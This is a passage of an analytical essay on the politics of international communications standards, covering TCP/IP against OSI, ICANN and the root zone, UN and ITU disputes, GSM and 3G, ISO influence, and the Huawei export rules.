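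### Krasner's account of power

The best scholarly support for the White House claim is *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), in which the political scientist Stephen Krasner examined radio broadcasting, spectrum allocation, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). He found that the distribution of national power explained the rules, or the lack of them, better than any effort to find the most efficient arrangement. Countries mostly agreed that they needed common standards but argued over which to choose, as in the bargaining example.

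Krasner found that strong states had "simply done what they pleased" where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles. No common rules emerged in these cases, the clearest of which are broadcasting across borders and remote sensing. Where power was more evenly spread, states agreed on rules. They had little conflict if they cared only about avoiding chaos, and much more if the choice of rule favoured one side. New technology changed the balance of power, and the rules then changed too.

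Intelsat fits Krasner's explanation well up to 1973. The United States got most of what it wanted while no other Western country could launch a satellite, and had to accept less as others grew stronger. The 1984 decision fits in one respect, since a powerful country overrode more than 100 others. But American power had not grown since 1964, while the American government's view of monopoly had changed. Cowhey (1990) argues in *The international telecommunications regime* that new technology set off a successful political attack on telephone regulation inside a few key countries, and that this attack opened the way for the global challenge. His explanation better accounts for why the United States turned against Intelsat, which it had created, while Krasner's helps explain why it was able to.

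The spectrum case is harder for Krasner to explain if power means owning satellites. Countries that owned none secured reserved places because they had votes and because satellite owners needed other governments to respect their frequencies. Krasner can count both as bargaining power, but then we need a way to measure that power before the result is known, or the theory will fit any outcome. His account does fit the limits of what these countries won. Their gains were largest for television satellites, which hardly existed, and smallest in the conventional bands, where the owners had most to lose.

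Krasner's evidence supports a weaker claim than the one on the White House website. In broadcasting and remote sensing, strong states managed only to avoid rules they disliked. He also expects rules to change when power shifts, but gives no fixed period for this. The American majority in Intelsat lasted about nine years, and the policy of a single global system lasted about twenty.

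## Internet protocols, names and addresses, 1974 to 2026

While Intelsat's members were reducing the American share of its votes, engineers in several countries were arguing over how computers in different places should exchange data. IBM, which sold most of the world's large computers, and the state telephone monopolies, which owned the lines in most countries, backed different standards. The internet runs on a third, which a small group of researchers wrote for the US Defense Department and gave away. The American government also had formal authority over changes to the internet's system of names until 2016.

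### The rival protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data. The rival protocols of the 1970s all used packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks that can share a line with other traffic. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation in California and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory invented it independently in the 1960s. In 1969 researchers paid by the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built the first such network, the ARPANET.

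The engineers disagreed about whether the network or the computers at either end should keep track of the packets. With a "virtual circuit", the network sets up a connection between two computers, much as a telephone exchange does, and delivers the packets along it in order. With "datagrams", designed by the French engineer Louis Pouzin, the network handles each packet separately, and the computers at either end put them in order and ask again for any that are missing. The historian Andrew Russell explains in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013) that IBM and the telephone monopolies favoured virtual circuits to protect the revenue of their existing businesses. A telephone company can charge for managing connections, but has little to sell except capacity if it only carries datagrams.

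| Standard | Main backer | Date | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems Network Architecture (SNA) | IBM | 1974 | Virtual circuits, linking terminals to a central computer |
| X.25 | Telephone monopolies, through an ITU committee | 1976 | Virtual circuits |
| Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) | The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Reference model, 1984 | Both, as options |
| TCP/IP | US Defense Department | Design published in 1974, required on the ARPANET from 1983 | Datagrams |

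Supporters of datagrams first tried to get them adopted as an official standard. In 1972 researchers from the United States, Britain and France formed an international working group chaired by Vint Cerf, then at Stanford. In 1975 they agreed on a protocol and sent it to the ITU's committee for telegraph and telephone standards. The committee, dominated by telephone engineers, rejected the proposal as risky and untested. Pouzin remarked that they did not mind packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". He publicly criticised the French telephone authority, and his own network, Cyclades, lost its government funding between 1975 and 1978.

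Cerf resigned as chairman and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA. They had already published a design that drew on Pouzin's datagrams. At ARPA they could develop it with a small community of contractors, without needing the consent of telephone companies or foreign governments.

Many of the others joined a new ISO committee, which British computer makers had proposed in 1977 as a way to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Its chairman, the American database expert Charles Bachman, divided the work of a network into seven layers, from the physical cable up to applications such as e-mail, so that separate groups could write a standard for each. But anyone with an interest could take part, and IBM's delegates were skilled at steering the arguments in their company's favour. The computer and telephone engineers never settled their dispute over virtual circuits, so they wrote both designs into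 the standard, which made it larger and more complicated.

### Why the free protocol won

In the mid-1980s OSI seemed certain to win. The European Economic Community, governments on three continents and most large computer companies supported it. The United States officially supported it too. The Defense Department accepted a 1985 recommendation to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers starting in August 1990.

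TCP/IP spread anyway, mainly because it was free, it worked, and ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. A company that wanted to use OSI had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO and then write or buy the software. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, said a computing manager had to choose between something "free, available" and something more complete but expensive.

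TCP/IP also had users early. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. By 1987 the US National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, was paying for two more TCP/IP networks, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). In a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, the network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) thought the article paid too little attention to this head start.

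The OSI committees were also slow. Hundreds of engineers attended OSI meetings, where delegates could dispute the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, got a standing ovation at a 1989 meeting in Europe for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto world standard.

Governments in Europe and Asia supported OSI, so public money alone cannot explain why TCP/IP prevailed. American money had bought working software that anyone could copy and a network already running on it, which mattered more than the funding itself. *Theory before Policy*, a book chapter on how governments and companies come to change the rules of communications markets, argues that the US government made a huge difference by in effect choosing one engineering community over another. That seems right for ARPA and the National Science Foundation,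 though the Commerce Department was telling agencies to buy OSI products at the time.

TCP/IP won although IBM and the telephone monopolies, the largest owners of computers and lines, had much larger networks than ARPA when the contest began. The American government had only a small research network, and from 1985 its declared policy was to move away from TCP/IP. This counts against the idea that whoever owns the infrastructure writes the standard, and fits much better with the argument that early use makes a system hard to replace.

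Giving the protocol away also limited what the United States could do with it. Marconi could refuse to let other makers' customers use his stations, but the US government has no licence to withdraw because nobody needs one to use TCP/IP. The designers could not easily change the protocol either. In 1992 several leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains the protocols, suggested using parts of OSI to deal with a coming shortage of addresses. The engineers present were furious and removed those leaders. The engineers settled on their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but the installed base that had defeated OSI also slowed the adoption of IPv6, which carried only about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013.

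### The root zone

Computers on the internet find each other by numbers called IP addresses. People prefer names, which the domain name system translates into addresses. Suppose somebody in Canada wants to visit a site whose name ends in .fr. Their internet provider's computer gets the list of .fr servers from a root server, then the list of the site's name servers from a .fr server, and finally the site's address from one of those name servers. It stores each answer for a while, so it rarely has to go back to the root server.

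Each root server holds a copy of the root zone, a small file that lists the servers for every top-level domain, such as .com, .fr and .ru. Twelve organisations run the root servers under thirteen names. Nine are American, including NASA, the US Army and the University of Maryland, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The twelve organisations run copies of their servers all over the world.

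Until October 2016, the US Commerce Department had to authorise changes to the root zone file, which lists top-level domains such as .fr. A domain's operator sent its request to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California that did this work under a contract with the department. ICANN checked the request and passed it to the department for approval. Verisign, an American company with a separate government agreement, then edited the file and sent it to the root servers. If the department had ordered Verisign to remove .fr, internet providers' stored copies of the .fr record would have expired within about two days, and names ending in .fr would have stopped working for most people outside France.

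The department had less power than this suggests. No law requires an internet provider in Paris or Moscow to use the American file, and any government could tell its providers to use a copy that still included .fr. Such an order would probably have split the root into several versions, so that the same name could lead to different places in different countries. As in the bargaining example, other countries had a poor outside option while the common root worked for everyone, but that option would have improved as soon as Washington abused the root. There is no public record of the department refusing a change that ICANN had approved.

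The same ICANN contract covered the top level of the address system, where ICANN hands large blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries, which divide them among providers. American universities, companies and agencies had received many of the biggest blocks before the registries existed, and Americans still hold roughly two fifths of the older type of address. Early users kept what they had, as with satellite orbits, while latecomers had to buy or share addresses.

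### ICANN and the two UN summits

In the 1990s one computer scientist, Jon Postel of the University of Southern California, managed the internet's names and numbers under government research contracts. He and the Internet Society, an association of internet engineers, planned to hand the naming system to a new international body with the ITU's help. In January 1998 he persuaded the operators of most of the root servers to copy the root zone file from his computer instead of the official server. American officials made him reverse this within days. Farrell and Newman write that the government ended the wider plan by threatening Postel with criminal sanctions.

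The Clinton administration wanted the private sector to lead. In 1997 Ira Magaziner, the President's adviser on internet commerce, had drafted a policy that opposed government regulation and favoured self-regulation by business. ICANN, founded in 1998, followed this model: companies, engineers and user groups would make policy on names, and governments would only advise. The Commerce Department's contract with ICANN gave Washington an implicit veto, which Farrell and Newman interpret mainly as a safeguard against other states or international organisations taking ICANN over. The administration said it intended to withdraw by September 2000.

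The United States kept its oversight role for another sixteen years, and other governments resented it. *The World Summit on the Information Society*, by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), describes intense arguments over internet governance at both sessions of that UN summit, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Brazil, China and others wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee the naming system. In June 2005 the United States announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone. That autumn the European Union, until then an American ally on the question, proposed an arrangement that gave governments a larger role, and the United States strongly opposed it.

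The Tunis compromise left ICANN and the contract alone. Governments got the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to companies and campaigners that can discuss anything and decide nothing. They also agreed to start a process of "enhanced cooperation" on public policy, without saying what that meant. The United States had almost every other government against it on the principle and still lost nothing of substance. It could simply decline to agree, because the system was already running and a failed summit would leave it in place. (At the 1906 radio conference Britain had lacked this advantage, since its ships needed foreign coast stations.)

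The US government once came close to using the contract for its own ends. In August 2005 a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of Americans had written to complain. The request gave foreign governments an example of the interference they were worried about, three months before they met in Tunis. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007, and an independent review panel found in 2010 that this had broken ICANN's own rules. The domain went into the root in 2011, after a delay of about six years, with the American contract still in force.

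### The vote in Dubai, 2012

Governments tried again through the ITU in December 2012, when its members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that says little about data networks. A group of countries led by Russia drafted a proposal to give states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but withdrew it during the conference. The milder texts that remained were articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, which the United States considered a pretext for regulating content, and a non-binding resolution that invited members to discuss internet policy at the ITU.

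The formal vote was on a proposal by African countries that the preamble recognise a right of member states to have access to international telecommunication services. Sudan and Cuba, both under American sanctions, had complained that they could not use some internet services. Iran called for the vote, and the text passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign the treaty. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai. The 55 that did not included Canada, Japan, India, Kenya and nearly all of the European Union.

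The United States lost the vote, but the majority could not bind the states that refused the new treaty. It governs relations among the states that accepted it, and the 1988 version still applies between them and the rest. The countries that refused had most of the world's internet infrastructure. They were able to stay outside the new rules, but they did not win over any of the 89 states that signed.

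### Snowden and the end of the contract

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), released documents describing how the agency collected foreigners' communications from American companies and cables. Brazil reacted most strongly. Most Brazilian traffic to Europe passed through American landing stations, as did messages between Brazil and Iran, according to one NSA slide. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) describes Brazil's two responses.

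After Edward Snowden's documents were published, President Dilma Rousseff protested at the United Nations, and in 2014 Brazil held a conference called NETmundial on how to change internet governance. Brazil and the European Union also sped up work on EllaLink, a direct cable between them that engineers had planned in 2012, before the leaks. Each of its four fibre pairs can carry about 78 times as much as the only earlier direct cable. France and Germany had subsidised their own cables a century earlier, also to avoid relying on cables controlled by another country.

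In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the IETF and the regional registries called for a faster end to the special American role. Until then Washington had relied on these organisations as its main argument for keeping the existing arrangement. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up the contract, on the condition that no government-led or intergovernmental organisation took its place. After two years of negotiation ICANN's members agreed on new bylaws that let its constituent groups overrule or dismiss the board. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans said the government was giving the internet away. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

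Farrell and Newman attribute the decision to the renewed pressure of 2012 and Snowden's disclosures. This plausibly explains the timing, but the United States had promised in 1998 to withdraw, and the condition it set in 2014 was the one it had cared about since Magaziner. It gave up a veto it had hardly used, and in exchange the private-sector model gained support from governments, such as Brazil's, that had wanted to replace that model. The handover looks more like a settlement made while the United States could still choose the terms than a defeat.

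### Watching without cutting off

Farrell and Newman use the internet to test their theory that a state needs both a network hub and the right domestic institutions to exploit it. The United States clearly had the hub. About 97 percent of intercontinental internet traffic travels over roughly 300 cables, and a handful of American companies handle much of the world's data. Farrell and Newman also cite an estimate that 70 percent of global web traffic passes through northern Virginia, but that figure is probably far too high. If ownership were enough, Washington should have been able both to watch other countries' traffic and to cut them off.

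The US government could certainly monitor internet communications. Foreign intelligence laws let it compel companies to hand over data on people outside the United States, under a programme called PRISM, and telephone companies such as AT&T gave it access to the main cables. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us". European governments also spied, but they had no comparable hub and relied heavily on intelligence the Americans shared.

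The US government did not cut countries off from the internet. Farrell and Newman argue that it had few legal means of ordering companies to exclude anyone, because in the 1990s it had committed itself to keeping online business free of state control. In finance, by contrast, European law, backed by American pressure, forced the banks' messaging network SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. The US government wrote exceptions into its own Iran sanctions so that technology companies could keep serving ordinary Iranians online.

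This test is hard to interpret because, as Farrell and Newman say, successive administrations also believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies. A government that does not want to cut anybody off will look much the same as one that cannot, and the theory depends on the difference. Two later pieces of evidence help a little in telling them apart.

Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked American courts to let them seize .ir, Iran's national domain, from ICANN. In August 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington refused because the seizure would harm everyone else who relied on the domain name system. The US government took ICANN's side and supported the legal obstacle to the seizure.

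On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and Russia's other national domains and to shut down the root servers in Russia. He also asked the European address registry to withdraw Russian IP addresses. Both refused. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied on 2 March that it had to stay neutral, had no power to impose sanctions, and had procedures that did not allow it to disconnect a country on request. By contrast, the European Union barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT the same day.

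Ukraine had no authority over ICANN, so the refusal of its request does not show what ICANN would have done if Washington had asked. Washington did not ask, and in April 2022 the US Treasury issued a licence that kept internet communications with Russia outside its sanctions. American sanctions law already limited the President's power over personal messages and published information, but the licence went further than the law required, which suggests that policy mattered at least as much as institutions.

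The United States can, however, shut down individual sites. Verisign, in Virginia, runs .com and .net and must obey American court orders about names in those domains. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 web addresses that it said an Iranian state broadcasting group was using. One belonged to the television channel Press TV, which was soon back online under .ir. This power does not extend to names in other countries' national domains, so it mostly affects people who did not expect to need one.

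### What the United States kept

The contract had been a small part of American influence over the internet. ICANN is still a California company under American law, and Verisign still edits the root zone, now under an agreement with ICANN. The Commerce Department kept a separate agreement with Verisign that caps the wholesale price of .com names, and renewed it in 2024. Nine of the twelve organisations that run root servers are still American, as are the biggest cloud, search and social media companies.

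Countries do not vote in the technical bodies. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, and the engineers decide by rough agreement and by whether the software works. This favours companies that can pay people to attend for years. American firms such as Cisco and Google have been among the largest contributors, as has the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. When Huawei and its partners wanted to replace the internet's basic protocol with a design called New IP, they took it to the ITU in 2019, where governments have more say. European governments and the IETF objected, and it did not become an ITU standard. The American advantage comes from the technology already in use and the choice of forum, and it would probably survive a good deal of Chinese investment in cables.

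Ownership has protected American preferences much less well on matters of law. Anyone could once look up the name, address and telephone number of whoever had registered a .com domain, and the United States wanted the details to stay public to help the police and trademark owners. A European data protection law took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. That month ICANN told registrars they could hide the personal details, and most did so for customers everywhere. The European Union had no special authority over the naming system, but registrars wanted European customers and did not want to run a separate system for them.

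China went further and excluded Facebook, Google and others while it built its own companies, but it uses the same protocols and root as everyone else. Farrell and Newman doubt that small states or liberal democracies could copy this. China is the clearest case of a country that accepted the technical standards of an American-centred network and rejected almost all the rules that Americans hoped would come with them.

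Komaitis, a former policy director at the Internet Society, thinks the rest of the advantage is now at risk (*The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon*, 2026). He says other countries tolerated an American-centred internet because Washington mostly refrained from using it against allies. The second Trump administration, he argues, openly treats chips, cloud services and data as leverage, and has told diplomats to oppose foreign rules that keep data at home. Allies therefore pay for alternatives in case they need them. His essay is an opinion piece and includes no measure of how many countries have moved, or how far. Censorship during the Boer War set off the same reaction, and on that precedent the alternatives could take decades to matter.

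### The reviews of 2025 and 2026

The UN's twenty-year review of the summits ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The negotiations had gone badly for months. According to Afnic, the association that runs .fr, delegations challenged dozens of paragraphs, and the President of the General Assembly had to intervene after a fourth draft failed.

The private-led model did well at the UN General Assembly's high-level meeting. The *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* states that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature", meaning that companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside governments. It also makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent. It repeats the promise of enhanced cooperation that developing countries had won in Tunis, but still does not define the term.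 ICANN's chief executive, Kurtis Lindqvist, spoke in the debate on the same day and in the same hall as the member states (ICANN, 2025).

The United States let the text pass, but its delegate had "serious reservations" about international organisations setting a standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). The delegation also rejected passages on disinformation and hate speech and on the UN's work on AI. Washington had been defending private leadership against the UN since 1998. By 2025 most governments had accepted that position, at least on paper, but the United States objected to the forum in which they did so.

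The older dispute about the ITU is still open. Its members met in Doha for three weeks in November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that, just before the meeting opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to how the ITU reviews the telecommunication regulations. Other proposals would have reopened the treaty or ended the review. The Internet Society opposed new negotiations and cited the split in Dubai. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 countries signed the final documents. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled the internet proposals, and only authorised users can read the provisional text.

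The members also re-elected the ITU's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to a second four-year term, as Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) reports. She first won the post in 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, by beating a Russian candidate 139 votes to 25. Many of the countries that voted for her had signed the Dubai treaty that the United States refused to sign.

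## Mobile phone standards and the committees that write them, 1982 to 2026

Influence over mobile phone standards has come mainly from organisation, patents and years of committee work, as it has for the standards of most manufactured goods. No country has owned most of the world's mobile networks the way Britain once owned most submarine cables. Local operators run the networks under national licences, and manufacturers from Europe, Japan, the United States, South Korea and China have competed to supply them.

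### How GSM spread

The first mobile networks were analogue, and most countries chose their own frequencies, so a phone rarely worked abroad. In 1982 European governments and telephone companies backed a common digital successor, the Global System for Mobile Communications (GSM). According to *Wireless Infrastructure*, a book chapter on the politics of mobile networks, political leaders saw GSM as a way to advertise European integration.

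The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) worked out the details of GSM, using weighted votes that gave established companies a prominent role. ETSI's standards are voluntary, but European policies in practice required every operator to use GSM, and a directive made member states use the same frequency band for it. Manufacturers could then sell one design across the continent, which cut their costs. African governments had long bought from European suppliers and followed the European frequency plan, and much of Asia tended to do the same. GSM became the leading second-generation (2G) standard.

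Motorola, an American company, held many patents that GSM needed and could have caused trouble. But it made no switching equipment and was smaller than its European rivals, so it exchanged licences with them and did well in Europe as a supplier of radio equipment. Japanese and smaller European manufacturers complained that the terms favoured the largest companies. According to the chapter, the bargain was mainly meant to keep Asian competitors out.

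The United States had a bigger single market than any European country but let its operators choose their own technology. Some chose time division (TDMA), in which calls take turns on a frequency, and others code division (CDMA), in which calls share the frequency at the same time and the phone separates them by a code. This slowed the building of a national network, and Americans already had cheap, reliable landlines. Japan's standard differed enough to keep foreign suppliers out and never caught on abroad. Washington pressed Japan to license an operator that used Motorola's technology, and then to find frequencies for it in Tokyo, but the rest of the Japanese market remained incompatible with American equipment.

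Europe agreed on GSM before it led in mobile equipment. In 1982 there was hardly any mobile network to dominate, so Europe did not owe GSM's success to already owning one. GSM's history does support the best case for the White House claim in one respect, because a large market that settled early on one system built up an installed base that other countries had good reason to join.

### The failure of the single third-generation design

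In 1985 governments and companies began planning a third generation (3G) through the ITU, with one design and one frequency band for the whole world. By the 1990s Europe and Japan were ahead of the United States in mobile networks and expected the new system to build on their lead.

Their engineers chose CDMA because it could carry more data on the same frequencies. Qualcomm, a young Californian company, controlled the essential patents. Large manufacturers had usually licensed their patents to each other for little or nothing while they developed a standard, because they made their money by selling equipment. Qualcomm was too small to compete with them in manufacturing, so it insisted on royalties and a say in the design.

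The European and Japanese companies responded with W-CDMA, a version of CDMA that included features of GSM. They said these features would improve performance, but they also intended them to produce patents they could use in bargaining with Qualcomm. Japan's largest operator, NTT DoCoMo, urged the ITU to approve only W-CDMA, which would have reduced the value of its main Japanese rival's existing network. Qualcomm refused to license its patents for the proposed standard. This made a global standard nearly impossible, because the ITU's rules required every significant patent holder to consent.

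The Clinton administration supported Qualcomm. CDMA had done well after the American auctions of radio frequencies, which let the winners choose their own technology, so the administration could present CDMA's success as proof that its policy worked. Operators in South Korea and Latin America also used CDMA, so the Europeans could not describe the dispute as North America against everyone else. New trade rules meant that the European Union could not safely require every operator to use W-CDMA. It required each member state to have at least one operator using W-CDMA, and expected the others to follow.

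In 1999 the two sides compromised. Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer, took a licence and bought Qualcomm's network equipment business, and Qualcomm let the GSM companies build W-CDMA. The ITU then approved several designs, chiefly W-CDMA, Qualcomm's CDMA2000, and TD-SCDMA, which depended largely on Chinese support. China delayed its 3G networks until 2008, when TD-SCDMA was ready.

Europe therefore lost its chance to choose the world's next mobile standard while GSM was still dominant, about seventeen years after backing it. In terms of the bargaining example, Qualcomm had a good outside option, since American and Korean operators would use its system whatever the ITU decided. The GSM companies had a poor one, because W-CDMA needed Qualcomm's patents. But Qualcomm could only block a single standard and collect royalties. It could not make GSM operators use CDMA2000, and most of them chose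 W-CDMA.

The split ended with the fourth generation. In 2007 Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, chose LTE, a design from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). European, Asian and American standards organisations had founded 3GPP in 1998 to develop the successor to GSM. 3GPP also wrote the fifth-generation (5G) standard, so GSM's lead passed to a committee that includes companies from every major manufacturing country.

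### Who gets their way in ISO and IEC

For most manufactured goods, the main standards bodies are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also run a joint committee on AI. Together they produce about 80 percent of international product standards. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on international standards whenever possible, so an ISO standard can determine what an exporter is able to sell. Engineers, mostly from companies, draft the standards in committees, and countries then vote on whether to adopt them, with one vote each.

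The political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, asked why some companies get the standards they want. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The managers' firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. The survey received 1,385 responses, a response rate of about 32 percent, which is twice the usual rate for business surveys.

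| Answer | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Standards will increasingly be developed internationally | 87% | 95% |
| Standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |
| Involvement, especially early, is important for influencing a standard | 73% | 79% |
| The firm typically knows about a new standard by the public enquiry stage, the last chance to change it | Under 70% | 83% |
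| The firm sometimes or often asks its national standards body for help | 13% | 38% |

American firms reported more often than European ones that the first draft of a new standard differed from what they already did. The gap was small (2.42 against 2.06 on a five-point scale where 2 meant "sometimes") but statistically significant. Economic power would not predict this gap, because the American and European economies were about equally strong, so their firms should have been about equally satisfied. Nor would the gap be expected if the committees simply found the best engineering solution, since neither side should then have been at a systematic disadvantage.

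Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how each side organises standards at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes on news from ISO and works out a single national position. The United States has hundreds of standards organisations, including about 300 trade associations and 130 professional societies. These organisations earn much of their income by selling their own standards, so they compete with one another and share information only with their members. American firms hear about new work later and often arrive without an agreed position, which makes their delegation easy to discount in a committee that works by consensus.

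After further adjustment for exports, the cost of switching to a new standard and other differences between firms, European firms were still 6.9 percentage points more likely than similar American ones to be involved "often", and 11.5 points less likely to be involved rarely or never. Company size made no difference. American firms did not make up for their lower involvement by working through their government. Only about 9 percent sometimes or often asked the Commerce Department to act for them, while 14 percent of European firms asked their own governments.

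*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises Büthe and Mattli's wider research, which includes the private board that writes international accounting standards. In accounting, American institutions inform firms early and combine their views, and American interests tend to prevail. This makes it harder to argue that Europeans are simply better at committee work.

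The product survey covered no telecommunications or electronics firms and no Asian country, so we cannot use it to learn how China gains influence or who shapes mobile standards. The firms reported their own success, and Büthe and Mattli did not check these reports against the texts of the standards. Firms that expect to win may also be more willing to take part, although many respondents wrote that involvement led to success.

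The survey also cannot rule out an effect of economic size, because it compared two rich economies of similar size. Büthe and Mattli expect poor countries to have much less influence, since committee work requires money and expertise. Voting rules could also explain the gap, because Europe has dozens of votes in ISO and the United States has one. They probably do not explain all of it, since firms have most influence over the early drafts, long before the final vote, but the survey did not measure the effect of votes separately.

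### Huawei and the export rules

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on its Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with goods, software or technology covered by American export controls needs a licence from the department. The controls also cover technical information, and Huawei took part in many of the committees where American engineers exchanged such information. An engineer who explained a design at a meeting with Huawei present might therefore be breaking the law.

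The department evidently saw the problem, because that same month it issued a temporary licence allowing American firms to work with Huawei on 5G standards. In August it removed that permission. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, reported in *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019) that the department had decided its existing rules "suffice" for standards bodies. The department also issued a *General Advisory Opinion* (2019) on standards work with listed companies. The existing rules exempted published information, but many committees restrict access to their drafts to protect patents and copyright, and their members could not tell whether the exemption covered them.

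Engineers at some American companies stopped engaging with Huawei on standards as a precaution, according to *US Commerce Department said to be drafting rule*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post (2020). Industry and government officials said that the Americans sat silently in meetings while Huawei gained influence.

In June 2020 *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, allowed American firms to share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop a standard in a recognised standards organisation. The department's announcement, *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage in Tech* (2020), acknowledged Huawei's "pervasive participation" in these organisations and quoted Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, who wanted American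 firms to push for their own technologies to become international standards.

This did not solve the problem, because the exemption covered only Huawei. Other listed companies also took part in standards work, and committee members often did not know who employed whom. In 2022 BIS extended the exemption to many other listed organisations, but not to those listed under certain other provisions, and by 2024 it had listed more than 400 more under those provisions. In the notice to a third rule, BIS (2024) wrote that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies. Some of these bodies had also begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The new rule removed most exchanges of less sensitive technology for published standards from export controls. BIS had concluded that the danger of giving up American participation "far outweighs" the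 risk of sharing. That September, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that a trade group, TTRA, still found the exemption too narrow and wanted BIS to treat all such exchanges as publication.

The United States could cut Huawei off from American suppliers but could not remove it from the standards committees, and the legal risk fell on the committees' American members. A country that restricts a foreign company's supplies can therefore lose influence over standards. The Commerce Department issued three rules over five years to repair the damage, and it is unclear whether they have done so.

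American firms probably lost some influence, but it is unclear how much. BIS relied heavily on comments from companies and standards organisations, which wanted looser rules, and it did not identify any standard that changed because of the lost influence. But a security agency has little reason to exaggerate the harm its own controls do, and administrations of both parties reached the same conclusion.

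### How much China's numbers mean

China's presence in standards bodies has grown quickly. Galante and Feldman (2025), in *Technical Standards*, report that it gained 233 leadership positions in ISO between 2013 and 2023, while the United States lost 139. China is a participating member of more ISO technical committees than the United States, Germany, France, Britain or Japan. It also more than doubled its leadership roles in IEC between 2012 and 2024. As of October 2025, China was due to host 32 ISO meetings and the United States 18.

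Galante, a former US intelligence official, and Feldman, a law student who has worked on AI for the American government, conclude that China is winning. They do not say which posts they count. By Büthe and Mattli's figures, ISO had 729 technical committees and subcommittees at the end of 2009, and 2,443 working groups below them. A gain of 233 posts would be very large among the committees but modest among the working groups.

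Patent counts give a similar impression. In May 2020 Silicon UK's *US 'To Allow Companies To Work With Huawei On 5G Standards'* described a study in which Huawei held the most 5G patents, ahead of Samsung, LG, Nokia, Ericsson and Qualcomm. Together the six held more than 80 percent of the total, and only Qualcomm was American. Such counts can mislead, because companies themselves declare which of their patents a standard needs, and one patent that nobody can avoid may be worth more than hundreds that engineers can design around. Galante and Feldman offer better evidence, reporting that Huawei now earns more from licensing its technology than it pays for other companies'.

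Büthe and Mattli's research gives some reason to think the posts matter. Their respondents valued early involvement most, and countries that supply chairs and secretariats have more opportunities to shape the agenda. China's ministries also coordinate positions in advance, so its delegates should find it easier than American delegates do to present a united view.

But holding a committee post does not let a country decide a vote, and ISO requires its committee chairs to act internationally rather than for their own country. In 2006 ISO members chose between two security designs for wireless networks, China's WAPI and one from an American-based engineering association. Both sides lobbied hard, but several countries doubted that WAPI was transparent or would work with other systems, and the American-backed design won. The vote also meant that China could not force foreign companies to use WAPI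 inside China. Huawei's New IP proposal later failed at the ITU.

Bjørkholt's doctoral thesis, *The Politics of International Standardization* (University of Oslo, 2025), comes closer to measuring influence. It compares the abstracts of each country's patents with those of the ISO standards published the following year, for standards negotiated between 2004 and 2021. If a country gets its own technology into standards, the two should be similar. China's similarity score rose over the period but stayed below those of the industrialised countries, while the American score fell slightly.

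This suggests China's influence is growing but still lags behind its number of posts. The measure is indirect, though, because a patent can resemble a standard when both describe the same common technology. It also relies on a database of American patents, which leaves out inventions that Chinese companies have patented only at home.

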